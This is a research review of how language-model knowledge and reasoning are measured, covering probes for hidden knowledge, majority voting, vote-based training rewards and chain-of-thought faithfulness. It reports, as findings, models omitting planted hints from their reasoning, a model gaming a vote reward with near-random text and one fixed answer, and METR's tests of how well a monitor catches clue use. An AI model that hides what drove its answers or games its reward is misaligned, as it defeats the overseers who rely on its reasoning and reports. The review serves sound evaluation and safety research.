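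Gemini 3 Pro encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, although researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage. It encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

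### Whether the passage gives the answer away

These findings depend on the passage test, which a model could sometimes pass by inference. One passage introduces the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. A model probably couldn't guess that name. Calderon and colleagues told Gemini to choose only answers that the passage determines but doesn't make guessable, and the smallest Gemma model could supply just 14% of them. However, a stronger model can infer more from the same passage. A good control would use passages about events too recent to be in the training data, where any correct completion must come from inference.

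A long passage helps a model find the answer even without inference. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a much smaller hint by starting the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. In 16 open-weight models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

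The first token can also help a model guess, as when one told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" guesses Paris. To test for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer and whose first tokens the model had found about equally likely. They then tried each question with both its own first token and its partner's. If the hint helped only by narrowing the options, the model should continue both tokens with equal confidence. The four models in this test continued the correct token more confidently 60–67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests they recognise some right answers they don't produce, but the preference is modest, so many of the corrected errors may still be educated guesses.

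WikiProfile's scoring rule also widens the gap between encoding and knowledge, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task or question would encode 99% of facts and know 66%, even if it had no particular difficulty with recall. Errors on the same fact tend to occur together, so the effect must be smaller in practice. Still, without thinking, GPT-5 answered all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, and both direct questions for 82.9%. Excluding the reverse questions therefore removes about half of its apparent recall problem.

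### Reversed questions and multiple choice

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They trained models on facts about invented celebrities, which the models couldn't have seen before, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains. A model that had read that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" could not name her when asked who directed it.

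*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a fact doesn't always give a fair test. For example, many films can premiere at one festival, so the question "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has no single answer. WikiProfile avoids this problem by adding the director's name, but the extra clue may also make the question easier.

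In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models had more trouble recalling answers to reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, and thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. But in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions but have more trouble recalling it in one.

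A model can recognize Oasis as the right option without storing the fact in both directions. It can use what it knows about Oasis to check whether the Boardwalk fits, which requires only the forward association. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, and reverse accuracy depended on training that made them predict the missing entity. The paper didn't study commercial models such as GPT-5, but its results make it risky to treat recognition as proof of a two-way memory.

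Multiple-choice questions also let a model eliminate wrong options. One reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and its four options include Friends Again, which the wording of the question rules out. Recognizing an answer is therefore a weaker standard than recalling it, but a model can fail to recognize an answer even when its internal computations contain it. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that a classifier applied to those computations could sometimes identify the correct option when the model chose another.

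### Ranking answers from inside the model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such a classifier to measure knowledge that a model never expresses. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Let *S*(*q*, *a*) be a score for answer *a* to question *q*, and let Ω be the set of all pairs of a correct answer *a* and an incorrect answer *b*. Then

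*K* = (1/|Ω|) × Σ 1[*S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)]

where the sum runs over all the pairs, and the bracket counts 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. *K* is simply the fraction of pairs ranked correctly.

The score *S* can be external or internal. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability of generating the answer or of calling it correct when asked. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's hidden state whether an answer is correct. The hidden state is the set of numbers the model computes as it processes text. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher *K* than any external score.

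One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked only three pairs correctly, since "BMW" was far ahead at 0.76. Asking the model whether each answer was correct ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

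The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. The probe beat the best external score for every model and type of question, by a relative average of 40%, equivalent to *K* rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3 8B, which implies about 49% for Mistral 7B.

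In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions, the model also never produced the correct answer in other words and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the answers to choose from.

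### Whether a probe reads knowledge or creates it

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up patterns that have little to do with the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training data and trained it on questions the model had already answered correctly. This partly answers the objection in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) that labels based on human knowledge may not match what a model has learned. Ranking answers to the same question is also a demanding test. *LUMOS* (2026) measures retention by a probe's average score on correct answers alone, so a probe could do well even if it scored wrong answers just as highly.

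The probe in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.) was trained on 500 questions of each type it was later tested on, enough to learn what a plausible author or manufacturer looks like. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models generate their own answers, ten features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes do. A text-only baseline would be the most useful addition to *Inside-Out*.

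The same paper has evidence that models can hold information they don't express. It tests whether a model can follow an ant's moves on a grid, using proposed endpoints that don't themselves reveal whether they are correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the two were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.54.

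Probes vary in how well they work on new material. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task often failed on others, whereas in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) probes trained on simple statements worked on short question answering. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes distinguished true statements from false ones less well as the wording became less like the models' training data. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that even an accurate probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

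The Volvo example shows that a probe can earn a perfect *K* even if it would reject both correct answers as a plain true-or-false classifier. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 chance of being correct and "Volvo" a 0.080 chance, just above "BMW Group" at 0.065. The 40% gap also depends on which external scores Gekhman and colleagues tried. They tested three, and a better prompt might reveal more of what the models know. Their results make hidden knowledge likely in these models, but how much there is remains uncertain.

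### Facts outside Wikipedia

Developers usually train on Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately picked facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could study small models too. The 95–98% figure is partly a result of that choice. Even their rare facts come from articles with an opening section of at least 50 words. GPT-5 got only 39% of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, the test of specialist topics, and WikiProfile can't show how many of the remaining answers it had stored. The method needs a passage that the model has probably seen, which is harder to find for a court ruling or a software manual. *Inside-Out* covers an even narrower range of subjects. Recall may well be the main obstacle for encyclopedic facts, but models may not have stored more obscure ones at all.

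### Three meanings of "knows"

GPT-5's score on WikiProfile depends heavily on what it means to know a fact.

| GPT-5 "knows" a fact if it can | Share of facts |
|---|---|
| Supply it in its original passage | 95.3% |
| Answer all four questions, with or without thinking | 84.1% |
| Answer all four questions without thinking | 61.8% |

The loosest meaning suits someone worried that a model has memorised private records, because the right passage could make the model reproduce them. The middle one suits a user who can wait for the model to reason before answering. The strictest is closer to what a model needs when it mentions a fact in passing in a long answer.

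The choice of metric matters as much for smaller models. Gemma 2 9B answered 22.7% of the questions in *Inside-Out* correctly when it generated one answer to each by taking the most probable token at every step. When it sampled 1,000 answers per question, at least one was correct for 49.8% of the questions, though some of those were surely lucky guesses. The probe ranked a correct answer first for 27.6% of the questions when the candidates always included the reference answer.

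Researchers define "encoded" differently. Sok and colleagues count a fact as encoded if any of 16 sampled chains of thought reaches the answer. They attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, but that group excludes thinking from its encoding test because a model might infer the answer rather than recall it.

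## Agreement between chains of thought as a measure of reasoning

A model can be consistent by giving the same answer each time it gets the same question, or by still getting a problem right when someone rewords it or changes the numbers. For example, a problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling 6 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 50. If a model answers 22 on nine runs out of ten, its answers mostly agree. An evaluator could test its stability by changing the number of trays to 7 and checking that the model answers 34. A model that had memorised the original problem would answer it consistently but might get the altered version wrong.

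### Taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard way of using agreement. Their method, self-consistency, samples *m* chains of thought for one question and picks the most common final answer:

*â* = argmax over *a* of Σ 1[*aᵢ* = *a*]

Here *aᵢ* is the final answer of chain *i*, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise. The share of the *m* chains that end in *â* is a measure of confidence.

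In "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models", Wang and colleagues sampled several chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. One question asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 when it took the most probable token at every step, because its reasoning left out the second stop. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. Voting over 40 chains raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher on questions where more chains agreed, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is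 unsure.

The vote compares only the final answers, so a chain with false steps counts as much as a sound one. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a chain correctly concludes that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but uses slightly wrong population figures. The vote also does not test whether the written steps produced the answer.

Majority voting is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Measuring pass@k requires an answer key to identify correct answers, and the result cannot fall as *k* grows. Majority voting selects an answer without a key, but sampling more answers can make the selected answer less likely to be correct.

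### Two models with the same agreement

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model's chains of thought are independent, each with probability *p* of being right. Two chains agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.6, this is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. For *p* = 0.4, it is also 52%, because swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves the formula unchanged.

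The majority's chance of being right does change. For an odd number of chains *n*, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where the sum runs over every *k* above *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With five chains, the two models compare as follows.

| | Each chain right 60% of the time | Each chain right 40% of the time |
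|---|---|---|
| Two chains agree | 52% | 52% |
| All five agree | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Majority of five is right | 68% | 32% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 88% | 12% |
| At least one of five is right (pass@5) | 99% | 92% |

Both models produce each split of the votes (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2) equally often, so an evaluator without an answer key can't tell the good reasoner from the consistently mistaken one. Sampling more chains doesn't help. With 101 chains, the majority is right about 98% of the time for the good reasoner and 2% for the mistaken one, but each split is still equally common for both.

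### When agreement predicts accuracy

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and a model's errors are often spread over several wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Two of its chains agree only 22% of the time, but the right answer will almost certainly be the most common in a large sample. If all its errors fell on one wrong answer, agreement would rise to 52% and a majority vote would usually be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates votes that fail because the model's most likely answer is wrong from votes that fail because the sample was unlucky. Sampling more chains fixes only the second kind of failure.

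In practice, agreement between chains of thought usually tracks accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found this pattern across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but it cautions against reading the share of chains that agree as the probability that an answer is correct.

That reading can be badly wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME but only 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. One possible reason is that wrong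 answers are more likely to coincide when there are only four options, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

Agreement was the least reliable guide for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On GPQA, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of the entries, and in 48% of those entries the majority was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often on the same questions, but its majority was right slightly more often (52% against 48%). This comparison used prompts without a chain-of-thought instruction. In a separate comparison, prompting GPT-4.1 mini for a chain of thought lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. The course participants didn't record which versions of the models they used. When Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement and no better accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm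 that its agreement was a worse guide.

Ding did not test models trained to reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3, an open-weight model whose thinking users can switch on or off without changing its parameters. Two sizes of the model answered every question on five benchmarks eight times in each mode. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random would match:

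*C* = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *nₐ* is the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. If three chains wrongly answer 12 and two wrongly answer 15, *C* is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4.

Thinking raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The comparisons cover only two models, and several of the differences are not individually significant. When Althoubi kept only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, thinking still raised the average in all nine comparisons with enough data.

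Thinking makes a model's mistakes more alike, so disagreement between its answers becomes a weaker sign of error. It also makes mistakes rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting gave both reasoning and non-reasoning models about a quarter of the improvement still available to them.

Some errors can't be detected from disagreement between samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all match the model's wrong default answer. According to Althoubi's summary, a detector that relies on variation between samples scored 0.46 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance, against 0.88 on other errors. The low score follows almost by definition, since the samples all agree.

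### Agreement as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's sampled answers, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. For mathematics, the scores usually come from an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote, so an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer among the samples and 0 otherwise. They trained models on the test questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA.

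At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to scattered errors. Suppose ten chains attempt a question whose answer is 3. Two say 7, one says 3, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 7, and the seven scattered answers correctly earn nothing, so 70% of the rewards are right. But the only chains rewarded are the two that wrongly said 7, and the correct chain gets nothing. The 92% therefore overstates how well the vote rewards correct answers.

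*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. Each training step sums the parameter changes computed from many questions. Changes based on correct labels share a direction across questions, while the errors that wrong votes introduce point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. If a fraction ε of the rewards flips at random, the expected step is (1 − 2ε) times the step from true labels. With 30% flipped, the expected step is 40% as long but points the same way. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same fraction by a common rule, choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, the step no longer pointed in that direction. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, majority votes and true labels gave the same average direction within the margin of error. Training on true labels still produced the better model,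 so small differences evidently add up.

Part of TTRL's gain may come from the model learning to stop and answer, which is useful but is a different skill from solving harder problems. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right and 22.3% of the hardest, a suspiciously small gap. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. Training shortened them to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on those questions to 71.2%. The same pattern would appear if, before training, the model often kept writing past its answer or never presented it in the expected form.

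Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested the same kind of reward on three sets of mathematics problems. On two of them, accuracy on separate test questions peaked about as high as it did in training with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which received the maximum reward because identical answers always win the vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a corresponding result for a single question, that training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

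*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a collapse in which Qwen2.5-3B gave wrong final answers despite correct working. Asked how much sucrose to use in a solution, it worked out the correct figure of 68.4 grams and then answered 0. It also answered 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Every chain agreed, so the model received the maximum reward even though both answers were wrong.

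Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse by stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of questions with known answers, by taking the votes from the original model instead of the one in training, or by training only on the easiest third of the problems. For the first method, known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough.

### Changing the question

*Co-rewarding* (2025) combines the two kinds of consistency. Training on majority votes alone eventually caused a sharp drop in performance, while training that also used rephrased questions remained stable. This is encouraging, but rephrasing can't rule out the failure in principle, because a model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to every paraphrase. Changing the numbers in a question is a stricter test, since the right answer usually changes with them.

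The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times to make 50 versions of the test. They reported that accuracy varied between versions and fell when only the numbers changed. They also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. For example, in a problem about how many kiwis Oliver picks over three days, they added that "five of them were a bit smaller than average", and some models subtracted those five from the total. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were imitating patterns from training data instead of reasoning.

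Chance accounts for some of the variation. If a model has a true accuracy of 90%, its scores on 100-question versions will have a standard deviation of up to √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points, so scores between 84% and 96% are unremarkable. The average over 50 versions is much more precise, but the original score comes from a single set of 100 questions. A drop of two or three points in one model could therefore be due to chance. Drops in many models are harder to explain this way, but all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would appear to decline.

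New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, especially if they are larger. But the effect of irrelevant remarks is far too large for either objection to explain. It may partly reflect a reasonable expectation that everything in a school word problem matters, but subtracting small kiwis from the total is still a mistake about what is being counted.

More recent tests alter other features that shouldn't matter. Ding shuffled the answer options in GPQA. Althoubi reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the original agreement was evidently on an option's position in the list.

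Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the logical form of syllogisms and varied the content. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are flowers" is invalid but has a true conclusion. A valid argument can have an absurd one, for instance that dolphins live in the desert because all things with fins do. They measured the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and plausibility point the same way and those where they conflict, and then calculated

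bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − gap)

If the groups are equally large, a model that gets 90% of the first and 70% of the second right has an overall accuracy of 80% and a penalised score of 64%. Six open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters averaged 58.1% on the English syllogisms. Prompting for a chain of thought raised the average to 72.0%, although that figure comes from a smaller part of the data. Mistral 7B improved only from 30.2% to 34.3%. Voting is unlikely to remove a bias towards plausible conclusions, since the bias pushes every chain the same way.

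A model can make mistakes even when it is consistent across different prompts. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts. At the same level of benchmark knowledge, more consistent models were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it.

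### Resemblance to a preferred chain

Instead of comparing a model's chains with one another, an evaluator can compare them with a chain that people consider good. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, a different group from the one behind self-consistency, built an Alignment Score for this purpose. People first selected correct, well-structured chains from model output to serve as references. The prompt shows the model a reference chain to imitate. A classifier then looks at every pair of steps in a chain and assigns probabilities to three options: one step entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The entropy of those probabilities,

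*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*

measures how undecided the classifier is about the pair. The program rescales the entropies of each chain to sum to one and computes a divergence *D* between the two sets, where 0 means identical. The score is 100 × (1 − *D*).

Across eight models, the average score correlated 0.88 with accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The score also correlated 0.87 with MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. Almost any measure that improves as models get better would correlate with both, so these results provide convergent but not discriminant evidence that the score measures reasoning.

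Individual results are less favourable to the Alignment Score. On three-step questions, Falcon-7B answered 23% correctly and GPT-4o 93%, yet their Alignment Scores were 73.4 and 78.8. The researchers also sampled several chains per question and kept the one with the highest score. Compared with majority voting, this raised the Alignment Score by 8.0 points on average and accuracy by 0.57 points. If a higher score meant much better reasoning, selecting for it should have raised accuracy more.

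This may be because the formula uses entropy, which is the same whether the classifier is 98% sure that one step entails another or 98% sure that it contradicts it (about 0.16 in both cases, if the remaining 2% is split evenly). A chain that contradicts itself can therefore match a coherent reference perfectly. The score may still be useful for checking whether a model has copied the layout of an example, which is closer to the task in the prompt.

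## Whether the written steps produced the answer

The steps a model writes before its answer are valid if each one follows from the problem or from an earlier step, and faithful if they reflect what actually determined the answer. A chain of thought can have either property without the other, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee either, so an evaluator can't judge the steps by comparing final answers.

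Suppose someone gives a model the baker's rolls problem, which comes down to 6 × 12 − 50, but accidentally leaves the answer, 22, in the prompt. Four runs might go like this.

| What the model writes | What determined its answer | Correct answer | Valid steps | Faithful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 12 = 72, and 72 − 50 = 22 | The written calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 × 12 = 72, and 72 − 50 = 22 | The leaked answer | Yes | Yes | No |
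| 6 × 12 = 62, and 62 − 40 = 22 | The written calculation | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 50 = 24 | The written calculation | No | No | Yes |

The first two chains are identical, so nobody can tell from the text which one is faithful. Many researchers still treat a chain of thought as an explanation of the model's behaviour. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the share was 38%.

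### Planted hints

Researchers usually can't observe what determined an answer, but they can try to control it by planting a hint. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by showing models several example questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written steps gave other reasons for choosing (A) and almost never mentioned the pattern.

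In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to newer models trained to reason. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they counted its chain of thought as faithful only if it mentioned using the hint. Across six kinds of hint, the chain of thought was faithful 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

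The rate depends heavily on the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in which the rate was 60% when the hint was an expert's opinion and 0% when it was grading code that gave the answer away.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that a flaw in the earlier test makes chains of thought look less faithful than they are. The test counts a model as having used the hint if it gets a question wrong without the hint and right with it. But when METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time.

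Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong without a hint. When given the hint, it uses it on 40 questions and says so every time, and it gets 18 of the other 60 right by chance. The evaluator would count all 58 correct answers as uses of the hint, 18 of them unacknowledged, and report a faithfulness rate of 69% when the true rate is 100%. Chen and colleagues corrected for guessing, but their correction assumes that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option. A model that can rule out one or two options will guess right more often than that.

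A chain of thought can omit a hint that influenced the answer without being false. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can influence many small choices in a chain, such as which option to examine first. The written steps may then lead to the answer but omit why the model made those choices. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more generally that the test assumes a model's internal computation can be described completely as a series of steps. These are good reasons not to call every omission a rationalisation, but a reader still cannot tell from the chain whether the professor's opinion mattered.

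The opposite mistake is also possible. A model might mention the professor's opinion in its written steps and then say it confirmed that opinion independently, when the opinion alone determined the answer. Whether those steps pass depends on how strictly the grader reads them.

Some chains of thought are unfaithful even when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions, such as answering yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether the second is longer than the first. If the model gives a fluent argument for both answers, something other than the stated facts presumably influenced at least one of them, perhaps a tendency to answer yes. A model that lacks reliable information about the lengths could also contradict itself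 occasionally, so the evidence has to come from a pattern over many pairs of questions. Models trained to reason did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

### Cutting and altering the chain

Another approach is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, sampled 100 chains per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. If the answer is the same wherever they cut, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the chain. They call this post-hoc reasoning.

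Their score is roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over the cutting points. It is 0 if no cut changes the answer.

| Test | Truncation score | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

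On AQuA, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, it also changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its chain of thought without benefiting much from it.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's chain of thought. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model continued to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The test counts this as reliance on the chain because the answer changed. But if the model had picked the option closest to 6%, it would have returned to 7.2%, and the test would have counted the chain as ignored even though the model had followed the altered step. The test would also count the chain as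 ignored if the model corrected the mistake.

An unchanged answer is also weak evidence of unfaithfulness because a model that can multiply 6 by 12 without written steps may still write them out, and its account may be accurate. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. Their score therefore partly reflects how easy a test is for the model, as the ARC Easy row suggests. They reported that larger models were less faithful on most of the tests, but larger models also need written steps less. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated the experiment with other families of models and disputes that the score measures faithfulness separately from accuracy.

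Two further checks were more reassuring. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the chain helped only by giving the model more time for hidden computation. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. Both results are for one model from 2023.

A changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either, because whatever biased the model may also have shaped its written reasoning. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. They found a direction in its hidden states that tracked both what the model judged good and what it judged true, then pushed the model along that direction towards a wrong answer and had it reason before answering. The model defended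 the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order by writing that "i" comes before "h". When they pushed it towards denying a connection between toads and frogs, it wrote about their differences, and when they pushed it the other way, it wrote about their shared classification.

In these cases the researchers' intervention determined both the chain and the answer. The answer did follow from the chain, so cutting the chain short might well have changed it. The experiment shows that such chains are possible, but it does not show how often they occur when nobody edits the model. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an earlier remark by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests of faithfulness measure the consistency of a model's outputs, not its internal workings.

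### Tasks that need the chain

METR's main reply to the hint experiments is that the hints were too easy. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the chain of thought. If the hint takes several steps to decipher, the model needs to write those steps out, so some trace of the hint should appear in the chain.

To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems with whole-number answers that the models had failed in all ten attempts without help. This made lucky guesses unlikely. METR also wrote 131 clues, some direct and some requiring work. A hard clue might give the answer as the last two digits of 123 × 456 + 789 − 35, which is 42. METR classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if a model that had to answer immediately solved it no more than 1% of the time.

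METR used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one, like Anthropic's, requires the chain to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a chain that shows every major step from the clue to the answer, even if it misdescribes where the clue came from. If a model wrote that it had seen the numbers in a dream but then did the right arithmetic with them, its chain would fail the strict standard and pass the relaxed one. Models often failed the strict standard even on hard clues, but among 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed one.

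The relaxed standard makes a high score easier to get, because a model that has to write out its arithmetic will show its steps almost automatically. But for catching bad behaviour, the steps may matter more than the model's admission. This is the idea behind monitorability, the degree to which an observer can detect a behaviour by reading the chain. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

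METR measured monitorability directly by using OpenAI's o3 to classify whether the model had used a clue, based on the problem, chain of thought and answer, but not the clue itself. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clue was simple enough to use without a chain of thought, o3 identified about 99% of the runs that used it.

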